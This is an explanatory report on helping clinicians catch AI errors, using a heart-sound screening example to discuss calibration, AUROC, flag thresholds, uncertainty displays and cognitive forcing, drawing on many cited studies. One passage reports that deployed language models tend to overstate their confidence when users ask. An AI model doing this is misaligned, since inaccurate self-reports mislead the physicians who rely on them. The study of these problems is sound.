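### Calibration error and AUROC

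Before turning a signal into a flag, the clinic should measure how good it is. *Calibration error* measures whether the numbers are honest. The usual version sorts outputs into bins by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and the share that were right in each bin, and averages the gaps, giving larger bins more weight:

calibration error = Σ (*n*<sub>*b*</sub>/*n*) × |average confidence in bin *b* − share right in bin *b*|

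Here *n*<sub>*b*</sub> is the number of outputs in bin *b* and *n* is the total. The result depends somewhat on the number of bins.

*AUROC* (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures discrimination. It is the chance that a randomly chosen wrong output gets a more doubtful score than a randomly chosen right one, with ties counting as half. A perfect signal scores 1 and a coin toss scores 0.5. Below 0.5, right outputs tend to get more doubtful scores than wrong ones.

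Suppose three versions of the heart-sound software each label 1,000 recordings and get 100 wrong. Each version displays only two confidence levels.

| Version | Labels at the higher confidence | Labels at the lower confidence | Calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 500 at 92%, 40 of them wrong | 500 at 88%, 60 of them wrong | 0 | 0.56 |
| B | 800 at 99%, 8 of them wrong | 200 at 54%, 92 of them wrong | 0 | 0.90 |
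| C | 800 at 70%, 8 of them wrong | 200 at 20%, 92 of them wrong | 0.30 | 0.90 |

Version A is perfectly calibrated but nearly useless for finding errors. A physician who checks the 500 labels it marks 88% finds 60 errors, and checking 500 labels at random would find about 50. With version B, checking the 200 labels marked 54% finds 92 errors. Version C displays numbers that are far too low, but it sorts the labels exactly as B does, so the clinic can fix it by replacing 70% with 99% and 20% with 54%. Replacing the numbers in version A would not help, because each group would still contain the same mix of correct and wrong labels.

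Something close to version A occurs in practice. *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models* (Alves and Vermeersch, 2026) compared several signals on 10,705 answers from a small language model, nearly all to reading-comprehension questions. The model's stated confidence had a calibration error of only 0.07, but its AUROC was close to 0.5. It took only eight different values, which left few places to set a threshold. The best signal came from a *probe*, a small classifier trained to predict from the model's internal state whether an answer was right. Its AUROC was 0.87 to 0.88, although its calibration error was 0.22. Probes require access to the model's internals and answers already marked right or wrong, and this one worked less well on kinds of question it was not trained on.

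In the same comparison, token probability reached an AUROC of 0.80 when Alves and Vermeersch averaged it over only the short answer, but 0.64 when they included the surrounding formatting and explanation. A developer could make that mistake without noticing, because the flag would still appear on some outputs and seem to work.

### How many flags, and how many errors they miss

Even a good signal produces mostly false flags when errors are rare. Suppose 200 of 10,000 outputs (2%) are wrong, and a signal flags 80% of the wrong outputs and 10% of the right ones. It will flag 160 wrong outputs and 980 right ones, so only 14% of the 1,140 flagged outputs are actually wrong. The 8,860 unflagged outputs will still contain 40 errors.

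The flag works well even though six out of seven flagged outputs are correct. Checking 1,140 flagged outputs turns up 160 errors, while checking the same number at random would turn up about 23. Operators need to know roughly what share of flags will point to real errors, or they may conclude that the flag is broken and start to ignore it.

The clinic can choose how doubtful a score must be before the software raises a flag. The table below assumes that scores for right and wrong outputs follow bell curves with the same spread, which makes this signal's AUROC about 0.93. The last column allows two minutes per check.

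| Right outputs flagged | Wrong outputs flagged | Total flags | True flags | Errors without a flag | Hours of checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 42% | 182 | 46% | 116 | 6 |
| 5% | 68% | 627 | 22% | 63 | 21 |
| 10% | 80% | 1,140 | 14% | 40 | 38 |
| 20% | 90% | 2,140 | 8% | 20 | 71 |
| 40% | 97% | 4,114 | 5% | 6 | 137 |

Each further error takes more checks to find. Moving from the 1% row to the 5% row adds about eight checks for each extra error flagged, moving from 10% to 20% adds 50, and moving from 20% to 40% adds about 140. If a missed murmur is serious enough, 50 checks, or 100 minutes of a physician's time, may be justified. To decide, the clinic has to compare the harm of a missed error with what else the physician would do in that time, so clinical and budget staff should set the threshold together rather than accept the vendor's default.

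The table also assumes that physicians catch every flagged error. If they catch 80% of the 160 flagged errors in the 10% row and none of the other 40, they catch 64% of all errors. And if they assume that unflagged outputs are correct, they may miss errors that they would have caught without flags.

Flags can help a hospital notice a malfunction, but the total number of flags is a poor guide. Suppose the error rate doubles to 4% and the flag works as before. It would then mark 320 wrong outputs and 960 right ones. The total would rise by only 12%, from 1,140 to 1,280, which staff could put down to a busy month. The share of flagged outputs that are wrong would rise from 14% to 25%, which is easier to see, provided physicians record what they find when they check.

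### How well language models' confidence predicts their errors

Published figures for the reliability of AI confidence vary too much to be summarized in one number. In *The Metacognitive Profile Atlas*, Cacioli (2026) asked 33 models available in spring 2026 to answer up to 1,500 exam-style multiple-choice questions and state their confidence. AUROC ranged from 0.498 for Gemma 3 1B, a very small model, to 0.806 for Claude Opus 4.6. On average, confidence separated right answers from wrong ones best on applied and professional subjects (0.750) and worst on formal reasoning (0.655) and natural science (0.662). Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.889 on applied subjects but 0.485 on natural science, where its confidence was no better than chance at identifying wrong answers. Cacioli warns that most such profiles of single models are unreliable, but sampling error does not explain a gap that large.

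Stated confidence does better on trivia questions. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) reports AUROCs of 0.956 for a DeepSeek model and 0.937 for Claude Sonnet. But each model answered only 99 questions, and DeepSeek got about 91% of them right, so its figure depends on nine errors.

Wrong outputs are harder to flag on tasks that resemble oversight. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026), two models' stated confidence had AUROCs of 0.73 and 0.68. If the signal in the example above had an AUROC of 0.73 and still flagged 10% of right outputs, it would flag about 34% of wrong ones and miss 132 errors instead of 40. When GPT-5-mini had to detect deception, Xu and colleagues found AUROCs of about 0.50 for all their confidence signals, including agreement among samples.

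Confidence can also mislead. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) tested six models on judging a writer's age from a text. For five of them, confidence was either unrelated to correctness or higher on wrong answers, and the models that did worst still stated confidence of 73% to 88%. For three of the models, having reviewers check only the low-confidence answers would have steered them away from the errors. This was one unusual task, and a clinic should not expect such results on ordinary questions about patients' notes, but it would need to test for the problem to know whether it had it.

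The error rate among answers above a given probability cutoff can differ widely between models. In *Benchmarking decision models against generative large language models on medical multiple-choice questions*, Freyer, Glauert and colleagues (2026) tested 13 decision models, which choose from a list of options and return a probability for each one instead of writing text, on 1,273 medical exam questions. Among answers with a probability of at least 90%, between 1.71% and 12.77% were wrong, depending on the model. If a hospital switched to another supplier's model and still checked only answers below 90%, the error rate among its unchecked answers could be about seven times as high.

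A reasonably accurate model can still state its confidence poorly, so the confidence signal needs its own test. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gave 15 models 200 questions and calculated the Brier score, the average squared difference between stated confidence and the result (1 for right, 0 for wrong). Lower is better, and the score reflects both calibration and discrimination. Guessing at random among four options and always stating 25% confidence would score 0.1875. Five of the 15 models did worse, several of them despite reasonable accuracy.

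A more accurate successor can make errors that are harder to flag. Cacioli found that Gemma 4 31B correctly answered 82.6% of the questions that the older Gemma 3 27B had got wrong with high confidence. But on the 32 questions that only the newer model got wrong, its stated confidence averaged 90.8%. Claude Opus 4.7 did better, averaging 71.5% confidence on the 31 questions that it got wrong and Opus 4.1 had got right. A clinic should therefore retest its flag after each update.

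Such a test needs many errors, so testing a good system means checking many outputs. In Cacioli's data, a typical combination of model and subject group contained 20 errors, and the 95% interval for its AUROC was about 0.20 wide. At an error rate of 2%, the clinic would have to check 1,000 outputs to find 20 errors, and might then know only that the AUROC was between 0.65 and 0.85. Testing on difficult cases can reduce the number of outputs to check, but the flag may behave differently on easy ones.

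A flag also helps only if the person who responds to it can do better than the AI. Xu and colleagues used confidence to choose, for each question, between GPT-5-mini's answer and the majority answer of people recruited online. Accuracy rose from 68.9% for the AI alone to 69.3%. The AI was wrong and the people right on only 8.9% of the questions, and those questions could not be identified from confidence. A cardiologist who can order an echocardiogram can add far more than an online volunteer answering a hard exam question, so a flag of the same quality should help the clinic more.

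### How people judge unfamiliar inputs

The clinic would not need a distance signal if operators could tell unaided when an input was unlike the training data. Liu, Lai and Tan (2021) ran an early test of this idea in *Understanding the Effect of Out-of-distribution Examples and Interactive Explanations*. They expected people to spot AI mistakes better on unfamiliar cases, since people may notice when a learned pattern no longer makes sense.

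Liu and colleagues used three tasks, with 1,296 online participants in each. In two, participants predicted from seven facts whether a defendant would reoffend or break the terms of release before trial. In the third, they guessed a person's profession from a short biography. To create out-of-distribution cases, Liu and colleagues trained simple models only on defendants above an age cutoff (25 in one dataset and 26 in the other) and tested them on younger ones as well. For biographies, they trained on texts of at least 281 characters and also tested on shorter ones. Each participant judged ten cases that resembled the training data and ten out-of-distribution cases.

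| Task | AI, familiar cases | AI, unfamiliar cases | People alone, familiar cases | People alone, unfamiliar cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breaking terms of release | 68.4% | 55.0% | 60.9% | 55.9% |
| Reoffending | 65.5% | 56.1% | 60.0% | 54.5% |
| Profession | 84.1% | 76.6% | 63.5% | 68.4% |

In the release task, participants agreed with wrong AI predictions less often when the defendant was young. The reoffending task showed the same effect under some conditions. But participants in the release task who never saw the AI's predictions also matched its wrong ones less often for young defendants. At least part of the effect must therefore come from the AI making errors that people would not have made anyway, rather than from people noticing that its advice was poor, as the researchers had hoped. People with AI help did not do significantly better than the AI alone on unfamiliar cases in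 any of the three tasks.

With biographies, participants were no better at rejecting wrong predictions on the unfamiliar short texts. Liu and colleagues suggest that people may have relied on the AI because a short text gave them too little information. But people working alone were more accurate on short biographies than on long ones, which doesn't fit that explanation well. People may have relied on the AI because they felt less sure of their own answers on short texts.

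Other researchers found a worse result. In *You'd Better Stop!*, Chiang and Yin studied how people rely on a model when its inputs change. *Human-AI Collaboration via Conditional Delegation* (2022) reports that people relied on the AI more in out-of-distribution cases, where it performed worse. These experiments give a clinic little reason to expect physicians to become suspicious at the right moments without help. However, the participants in the study by Liu and colleagues were not judges or clinicians, and experts might do better when the difference is one they recognise.

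Later experiments tested whether a signal helps. In *Warnings and Endorsements*, participants adjusted an AI's numerical predictions. The best strategy was to make larger adjustments when the input was unlike the training data. Participants who saw a mixture of familiar and unfamiliar inputs made adjustments that were too similar for both, and were 143% to 176% further from the best prediction than participants who saw only one kind. People could apparently learn how much to correct the AI when all the cases were alike, but had trouble telling different kinds of cases apart.

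In a second experiment, a warning on unfamiliar inputs reduced the distance from the best prediction by an average of 35%. An endorsement on familiar inputs reduced it by 28%, and using both reduced it by 49%. The benefit persisted in a third experiment that included inputs just outside the training range.

These are large gains from a signal that only compares each measurement with the range in the training data. The heart-sound software could check the patient's age in the same way. This check would help less with the new stethoscope that filters sound differently, unless the developer also measures the property that the filter changes. An endorsement needs more caution in the clinic than in the experiment, because a physician in a hurry could easily read it as confirmation that the label is right. It means only that the training data included similar patients.

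## Showing doubt so that operators act on it

Even a good signal helps only if the physician notices it, understands it and can act on it. The clinic can show the same doubt in several formats, and each gives the physician a different task.

| Format | Example | What the operator has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Number | "Normal, 86%" | Decide whether 86% is low enough to justify listening again |
| Verbal hedge | "I'm not sure, but the last echocardiogram seems to have been in March 2024" | Judge how much doubt the words express |
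| Highlighted passage | "March 2024", with the year shaded red | Work out what could be wrong with the shaded words and look it up |
| Traffic light | An orange light beside the label | Remember what orange means and what to do about it |
| General accuracy statement | "This software labels 95% of recordings correctly" | Work out what an average implies for this child |
| General disclaimer | "AI can make mistakes" | Decide, without further help, which outputs to check |

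The first four formats can change from one output to the next, but the accuracy statement and the disclaimer stay the same, so the physician cannot use them to tell which label is doubtful. They can only make the physician more or less careful with every label.

### Numbers

"Normal, 86%" can be a reason to listen again, even though it sounds reassuring. In the earlier example of a system that is wrong 2% of the time, 86% of the flagged outputs were right, compared with more than 99% of the rest, so 86% is low for that system. Physicians cannot tell that a figure is low unless the clinic tells them what is usual for the software.

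Confidence scores help in some settings. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) cites work by Tschandl and colleagues in which medical AI assistance improved diagnosis more when it came with confidence scores. In the paper's own experiment, people answered questions with AI help, and the displayed confidence did not strongly predict whether they switched answers. The effect of the displayed confidence depended heavily on the quality of the AI's explanation, so a fluent explanation may outweigh a low confidence score.

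A number showing the AI's certainty can also change how confident operators are in their own decisions. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants rated that confidence 0.2 to 0.4 points higher on a seven-point scale when the AI's certainty was high. Explaining the uncertainty to them made no difference.

### Hedges in words

A language model can express doubt in the answer itself, where the reader is already looking. In *I'm Not Sure, But*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) tested two kinds of hedge with 404 online participants. Each participant answered eight yes-or-no medical questions and could use any source. Three of the four groups also saw answers from a fictional AI search engine, based on answers Microsoft's Copilot gave in July 2023. Four of the eight AI answers were wrong. One of these three groups saw first-person hedges ("I'm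 not sure, but...") on half the answers, another saw impersonal ones ("It's not clear, but..."), and the third saw no hedges.

People given unhedged AI answers got 63.9% of the questions right. First-person hedges raised this to 72.8%. Impersonal hedges raised it to 67.9%, but that increase could be due to chance. People without AI did best, at 74.2%. They used their own internet searches for about 93% of their answers, compared with 19% in the group given unhedged AI answers.

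Because the questions had only two possible answers, Kim and colleagues' figures also give catch and keep rates:

| Answers shown | Catch rate | Keep rate |
|---|---|---|
| Group that saw no hedges | 33.0% | 88.5% |
| First-person group, answers without a hedge | 43.6% | 92.2% |
| First-person group, answers with a hedge | 52.0% | 89.2% |
| Impersonal group, answers without a hedge | 32.8% | 94.8% |
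| Impersonal group, answers with a hedge | 48.0% | 83.1% |

The researchers placed the hedges at random, so a hedge gave no information about whether an answer was wrong. People still caught more errors on hedged answers, probably because some of them checked. In the first-person group, participants reported doing their own search on 34% of hedged answers and 23% of unhedged ones. That group also seems to have been more careful with unhedged answers, which may explain why first-person wording did better overall.

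A clinic would attach hedges to doubtful answers, which should work better than placing them at random. But even if the hedges had marked every wrong answer and no correct ones, people who reacted as they did in this study would have caught only 52% of the wrong answers. People might take hedges more seriously once they learned that the hedges were reliable. They might also stop using the system, since first-person hedges lowered participants' stated wish to use it from 3.25 to 2.91 on a five-point scale.

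When a model's answers contain no hedges, readers get little sense of how uncertain it is. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, showed 301 people answers with explanations from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and a version of GPT-4o, all now several generations old, and asked them to estimate the chance that each answer was right. The models' internal probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.75 to 0.78. The readers' estimates scored only 0.59 to 0.60, so readers missed most of the information the models had about their own errors.

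Steyvers and colleagues then varied the wording. Readers were least confident in answers that began "I am not sure", more confident in those that began "I am somewhat sure", and most confident in those that began "I am sure". When the researchers kept only the responses whose wording happened to match the model's internal confidence, readers' estimates were better calibrated and better at separating right answers from wrong ones. Because the researchers selected these responses afterwards, the result suggests what a matched display could achieve, but the study did not test one in use.

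Readers trusted long explanations more than short ones, although the extra text did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones. A clinic that puts "I'm not sure" in front of three fluent paragraphs may therefore lose much of the hedge's effect.

Designers have to base hedges on a tested signal, because models do not reliably express their own uncertainty. The review *Adaptive Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) found that deployed language models rarely hedge without prompting and tend to overstate their confidence when users ask about it.

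When an AI expresses doubt, it should also give operators a way to check the answer. In *Keeping Agents Honest*, Asisof, Sou and Nißen (2026) studied how people verify answers in an online experiment with 196 people and a field study with 145. They argue that cues such as "I'm not sure..." motivate users to check. People who checked by reading the AI agent's explanation reported lower trust and reliance than people who opened the information sources, but found the process more seamless.

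Lower trust does not mean that the first group caught more errors. An explanation from the same system is also weak evidence that an output is right, since it can repeat the original mistake. If the clinic's assistant is unsure of an echocardiogram's date, the hedge should link to the echocardiogram report. Checking the report is better than relying on the explanation, and the link makes it almost as convenient.

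### Highlighted passages

Highlighting is meant to save time by showing the physician which part of an answer to check. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) compared three displays with a plain answer, giving each to 48 people. Participants answered eight hard medical questions, and the AI was wrong on four. The first display put a single uncertainty bar beside the whole answer. The second was a diagram that split the answer into a central claim and supporting or opposing points, each with its own uncertainty. The third shaded individual words red according to their token probability.

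None of the displays improved accuracy significantly. Participants got 65.7% right with the plain answer, 64.8% with shaded words, 64.6% with the diagram and 61.7% with the bar. Shading words made people agree with the AI more often, on 73.0% of questions instead of 67.4%.

Participants checked less when they saw the diagram. They opened links on 31.8% of questions, compared with 55.7% for the plain answer, and searched the web on 24.7%, compared with 34.2%. They may have felt that the checking had already been done. The bar and the diagram also made participants less confident in their own answers.

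The earlier experiment *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024) found the opposite effect on reliance. When uncertain passages were highlighted, people answering questions from the LSAT, the American law-school admission test, rejected more bad advice but also seemed to reject more good advice. The direction of the effect may depend on the task or the design. Highlighting did not clearly make people better at telling good answers from bad in either experiment.

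One reason may be that token probability also reflects wording. A model may give similar probabilities to "roughly" and "about" but a high probability to a false date. Shading low-probability words would then leave the date unmarked, and a reader may take that as a sign that it is correct. Highlighting supporting facts has a related risk. In a test with 63 students, *HoT* (2025) found that such highlighting tended to make them believe an answer was accurate.

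The clinic can reduce these problems by highlighting only facts that a physician can look up, such as dates, doses and test results, and linking each one to the record. It should also test whether the highlighted facts are wrong more often than other facts.

### A traffic light with an accuracy statement

The most direct evidence on physicians comes from a randomised trial by Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026), *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. Seventy-two physicians with training in AI each assessed six written cases. They could consult a ChatGPT-5.1 recommendation on each case, but the researchers had planted clinically significant errors in three of the six. In an earlier trial, described in NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, a 20-hour AI course was not enough to protect physicians from such errors.

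The control group saw only the recommendations. The other group also saw a statement of ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical tests, meant to remind physicians that it makes mistakes, and a numerical rating and coloured light for each case.

Lahore University of Management Sciences, which registered the trial, describes how the researchers planned to produce the light. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 would each state their confidence in the recommendation, and the average would set the colour:

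- Red meant that the average was below ChatGPT's accuracy on the medical tests.
- Orange meant that it was above that figure but below 100%.
- Green meant that all three models were 100% confident. Standard safety warnings stayed on the screen even then.

Reviewers scored the answers without knowing which group each physician was in. The scoring guide covered the list of possible diagnoses, the findings for and against them, the final diagnosis and the next steps. Physicians who saw the cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The cues probably helped, but the benefit could be anywhere from slight to substantial.

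Everyone in the second group saw both cues, so the trial cannot show whether the light, the accuracy statement or the combination produced the improvement. The score measured the quality of reasoning across all the cases, not the share of wrong recommendations that physicians caught. Half the recommendations were wrong, far more than a working clinic would tolerate, and physicians who see one error in fifty may pay less attention to the lights.

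Planted errors may also have made the light more useful than it would be in practice. GPT-5.1 was one of the three models rating ChatGPT-5.1's recommendations, and it may well detect an error that a researcher has added. But if GPT-5.1 made the error itself, whatever caused the error may also cause it to rate the recommendation highly. A clinic copying this design should use raters other than the model that wrote the recommendation.

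The colours can also mislead physicians. If ChatGPT's accuracy on the medical tests were 90%, an average confidence of 89% would produce a red light and 91% an orange one, although the two recommendations would be about equally doubtful. Many physicians would take red to mean "probably wrong", but if the ratings were well calibrated, the red recommendation would still be right about nine times in ten. The clinic could instead base each colour on how often past outputs with similar ratings were wrong, and state the action beside the light ("Orange: replay the recording"). Written instructions also help physicians who cannot distinguish red from green.

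### When a high accuracy figure makes operators doubt themselves

The accuracy statement in the trial by Qazi and colleagues was supposed to lower physicians' expectations, but a high figure could raise them. Suppose the heart-sound software labels 95% of recordings correctly, a physician judging unaided gets 85% right, and their errors are unrelated. When the two disagree, the software is right 77% of the time. A physician who knows only these averages has a good reason to defer to the software, and will then miss the errors that the clinic employs a physician to catch.

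However, average accuracy can be misleading for a particular child. Suppose the software is right for only 60% of infants with fast heart rates, while the physician is still right for 85%. When they disagree about one of these infants, the physician is right 79% of the time. But a physician who remembers the advertised 95% may defer to the software here too.

The clinic should therefore show how accurate the software and the clinic's own physicians are on similar patients. A physician who knows only that the software is weak on infants can't tell whose judgement is better. If the clinic has too few recordings to estimate accuracy for a group, it should say so on the screen instead of showing the overall average.

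### Disclaimers that fade into the background

A general disclaimer is easy to add and sometimes works. In *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, a permanent disclaimer was the only measure that significantly improved people's use of advice on the LSAT questions, reducing both the acceptance of bad advice and the rejection of good advice. On a second task, numerical estimation, none of the measures clearly helped.

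That experiment measured people's reactions to a disclaimer they had first seen only recently. A physician who uses the heart-sound software 20 times a week would see the disclaimer about 1,000 times a year. If 5% of labels are wrong, it would appear with about 950 correct labels and 50 wrong ones, and the physician would learn that ignoring it is usually harmless.

Todkar (2026), in *The Transparency Trap*, looked for signs of this fading in a small exploratory survey of 52 people, who rated from 1 to 5 how much a disclaimer had influenced them. The average was 3.40 for a bold disclaimer, 3.26 for a banner and 3.12 for no disclaimer. The differences were not significant, and the ratings are unreliable, since people who saw no disclaimer still reported being influenced by one. More usefully, one participant commented that the disclaimer made the AI seem aware of its limitations, which increased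 their confidence in it.

A disclaimer can also affect people's stated intention to check an answer more than whether they check it. Yu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of a Safety User Interface Bundle on Verification Intentions*, showed 200 Chinese adults aged 60 or over screenshots of AI answers. Half also saw labels such as "authoritative source A" and a note advising them to check the answers. This group's stated intention to check was 4.72 on a seven-point scale, compared with 4.41 in the other group. When participants could open a panel of source information, 42% of the first group did so, compared with 27% of the other, but this difference could be due to chance. The labels were generic placeholders, and similar labels in a working product could make an unchecked answer look as though it had sources.

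The clinic can keep a disclaimer for legal reasons but shouldn't count it as a measure against any hazard on its list. Physicians have more reason to pay attention to a warning that appears on one label in nine than to one that appears on every label.

### When the operator is just as unsure

*Referential Uncertainty in Human--AI Collaboration* (2026) describes an experiment by Zhang and colleagues in which showing the AI's confidence did not improve decisions, because people also struggled with the cases in which the AI had low confidence.

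Steyvers and colleagues also found that wording matched to the model's confidence helped participants recognise doubtful answers but did not make their own answers more accurate. Across the multiple-choice experiments, participants chose the AI's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different one, they were right 33% of the time, while the AI was right on 39% of those questions.

Showing alternatives may not solve this. Xu and colleagues, who passed 122 low-confidence questions to people, also tested showing them the model's two most likely answers. This greatly improved people's accuracy on the 46 questions that the AI had answered correctly, but gave no meaningful gain on the 76 it had got wrong, where participants adopted the wrong answer more often than not.

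A warning to a physician who has already listened twice should therefore point to new evidence or another person to consult. For the heart-sound software, that might be an echocardiogram or a cardiologist, and for the question about the child's last echocardiogram, it is the original report. If the clinic can offer neither for some type of case, it should consider withholding the AI's output, because a warning would only pass the doubt to someone who cannot resolve it.

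### Teaching with an AI that understates its confidence

Displays of confidence may also change how operators judge cases without the AI's help. *Miscalibrated AI Improves Human Calibration* (2026) tested this with 300 online participants who had no medical training. The participants looked at images of white blood cells and stated the probability that each was a blast, an immature cell that can indicate cancer.

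Participants first judged 100 cells and learned the right answer after each one. They then judged another 100 and saw an AI's prediction after each judgment. Finally, they judged cells with no AI and no feedback. The same AI, about 94% accurate, supplied all the predictions, but three groups saw them in different forms. One group saw its original probabilities, which were too close to 50% given its accuracy. Another saw corrected probabilities that matched its accuracy and were mostly close to 0% or 100%. The last group saw only "blast" or "non-blast".

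Only the group that saw the overcautious probabilities became better calibrated. Its calibration error, measured as an average squared gap, fell from 0.063 to 0.041, while the other groups hardly changed. At the start, participants in every group were close to certain on almost half of the cells. After seeing the overcautious probabilities, that group was close to certain less than 40% of the time.

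Participants did not learn which cells were difficult. Accuracy started near 70% and rose by about three to four points in every group. Participants seem to have copied the AI's general level of caution, which helped them because they had been overconfident. The same display might harm an experienced physician who already doubts too much. Participants took the final test in the same session, so the improvement may not last.

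If understated confidence teaches people better judgement, is it honest for a developer to display 75% when the system is right 95% of the time? A physician would reasonably read the number as a fact about the label, and might order an unnecessary echocardiogram because of it. Developers may also be tempted to overstate confidence, because in earlier work cited by the paper, people made more accurate decisions when an AI's stated confidence was exaggerated.

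The paper argues that the calibrated probability should remain available and accurately disclosed, and that any version altered for teaching should be explicit about its purpose. The clinic could follow this by using cautious probabilities only in practice sessions, with a notice explaining that they are lower than the calibrated ones. For real patients, it should show the calibrated probability. It is not yet known whether people still learn from the cautious probabilities after reading the notice, but a further experiment could test this.

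### A screen for one case

Suppose the software labels a recording from a nine-month-old "normal", and the clinic's signal flags it. The screen might look like this:

| On the screen | Reason for including it |
|---|---|
| **Listen again before using this label** | Gives the action first, in words, so that the physician does not have to interpret a colour or percentage |
| Software label: normal | Keeps the label visible but smaller than the instruction |
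| In our last audit, 14 of every 100 flagged labels were wrong | Explains why the check is worthwhile, and prepares the physician to find that most flagged labels are right |
| Fast heart rate: the software misses more soft murmurs in infants like this | Tells the physician what to listen for |
| Button: replay the clearest 10 seconds | Makes the check quick |
| If you hear a murmur or cannot tell, order an echocardiogram | Gives a physician who is still unsure a way to get new evidence |

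The screen omits the software's overall accuracy, which could lead the physician to defer to the software on a case where it is weak. It also omits the standing disclaimer, which would distract from the instruction.

An unflagged recording would show the label and the replay button but no green light, because some unflagged labels are still wrong. If the software cannot calculate the signal, for example because a file is damaged, the screen should read "We could not assess this label". Otherwise, physicians would think the software had assessed the label and not flagged it.

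The cardiologists would need to approve the rule about ordering echocardiograms, because it commits the clinic to more scans. If audits show that physicians replay most flagged recordings but still miss the murmurs, the clinic should change the instruction, perhaps by sending those recordings straight to a cardiologist.

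## Helping operators check an answer

A physician who has just read the label "normal" may expect to hear a normal heart when a screen prompts them to listen again. Whether they catch an error depends partly on when they see the label and partly on what they can compare it with.

### Judging before seeing the answer

The clinic could hide the label until the physician has recorded a judgement, which is one form of cognitive forcing. Other forms make operators wait for the AI's answer or ask for it. The idea comes from medical diagnosis, where physicians use checklists and deliberate pauses to interrupt quick judgements.

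Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three forms with 199 people recruited online. Participants looked at photographs of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrates, and chose a low-carbohydrate replacement with a similar flavour. A simulated AI named an ingredient to remove and suggested replacements. As an explanation, it gave the carbohydrates saved and the similarity in flavour. On a quarter of the meals, it named the wrong ingredient.

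Each participant worked with two of the designs. In the ordinary designs, the suggestion and explanation appeared immediately, sometimes with a confidence figure. In the forcing designs, participants had to give their own answer, wait 30 seconds, or click a button before they saw the suggestion. Another design had no AI.

| Design | Right ingredient, all meals | Right ingredient, AI wrong | Right ingredient, AI right |
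|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 42% | 49% | about 40% |
| Suggestion and explanation at once | 56% | 8% | about 72% |
| Cognitive forcing | 57% | 27% | about 67% |

The last column can be calculated from the other two because the AI was wrong on a quarter of the meals. On those meals, people who saw the explanation at once did no better than if they had picked from the list at random, which would have been right about 10% of the time. Forcing more than tripled the success rate on those meals, but people with no AI still did much better.

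Forcing may also have lowered the keep rate by about five percentage points. If that loss is real, forcing would lead to fewer right answers overall whenever the AI was wrong less than about a fifth of the time. A clinic might accept this to catch more missed murmurs, but it should not expect overall accuracy to rise.

The three forcing designs did not differ significantly, so the results give no reason to prefer a recorded judgement over a pause or a button. Participants found the forcing designs more complex than the ordinary ones. Those who trusted and liked a design more also tended to do worse on the meals the AI got wrong. A clinic that lets staff choose the most comfortable design may therefore catch fewer errors.

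Buçinca and colleagues also checked whether forcing mainly helps people who enjoy effortful thinking. When the AI was wrong, those people chose both the right ingredient and the best replacement 11% of the time with forcing and 2% without it. For everyone else the figures were 6% and 3%, a difference that could be due to chance. Both groups improved by similar amounts at choosing the right ingredient.

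Operators can still rely far too much on an AI's advice even if they record their own judgement first. In *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, all 400 participants answered each question before they saw advice from GPT-4o, which was wrong about half the time. On the law-school questions, 36.0% of answers were right before the advice and 46.1% were right after it. If participants had always chosen the right answer when either they or the AI had it, 62.1% of their final answers would have been right.

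One group in that experiment received reasons for an answer but not the answer itself, so participants had to work out which option the reasons supported. They rejected wrong advice more often than people who saw the answer, but took significantly longer. When estimating the number of beans in a jar, this group had to finish the AI's calculation. They were again better at ignoring bad advice, but by one measure they also used good advice less. Extra effort can make people ignore advice without helping them tell good advice from bad.

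### The heart-sound experiment

Schlicker and colleagues tested cognitive forcing on a task very close to the clinic's. Their 48 participants, 30 physicians and 18 final-year medical students, each classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal, with help from software they believed was 96% accurate. The researchers had set the software's labels themselves so that its accuracy fell over four blocks of ten recordings, from 90% to 60%, then 50%, and finally 0%.

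Half the participants saw the software's label before they heard the recording. The other half first listened, gave their own classification and rated their confidence in it. They then saw the label and could change their answer. Everyone could replay a recording as often as they liked.

Average accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. Schlicker and colleagues propose that human oversight succeeds if people with AI either beat the AI alone or do no worse than people alone. In the first block, participants did not meet the first criterion, since accepting every label would have given them 90% accuracy. In the later blocks they beat the software but did not meet the second criterion, because they did worse than participants judging without it.

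Judging first did not help overall. In the last block, participants who had judged first got 52% right, compared with 65% for those who saw the label first. Every label in that block was wrong, so these figures are also the rates at which participants caught wrong labels, and 52% is close to what guessing would give. The pattern across the four blocks differed significantly between the groups, but the gap in the last block is uncertain. The spread of scores implies a 95% interval from about 2 points in favour of judging first to 27 points against it. The experiment is therefore better evidence that judging first failed to help than that it does harm.

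Participants may have given up correct first judgements because they lost confidence in them. The accuracy of those judgements did not fall significantly as the software got worse, but participants' confidence in them did, and it fell sooner than their trust in the software. Schlicker and colleagues suggest that the advertised 96% may have led participants to doubt themselves instead of the software. In the meal experiment, a participant could look at the photograph again and see the overlooked ingredient, but here someone who disagreed with the label could only replay a sound they had already heard.

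When the researchers asked directly about changes, 37.5% of participants said they had noticed the software becoming less reliable, compared with 12.5% who had mentioned it without being asked.

The experiment has several limits:

- The blocks always came in the same order, so fatigue or practice may have affected the later scores.
- In the last block, the researchers also paired each sound with an image from a different recording, as an extra sign that something was wrong. The mismatch may have confused participants, so nobody can tell how much of that block's result came from the wrong labels.
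- Participants worked in a quiet room with no patient, no other test results and no competing tasks. A real clinic would give them more evidence but also more distractions.
- Software in use would rarely decline from 90% to zero within 40 cases, and a slower decline would probably be harder to notice.

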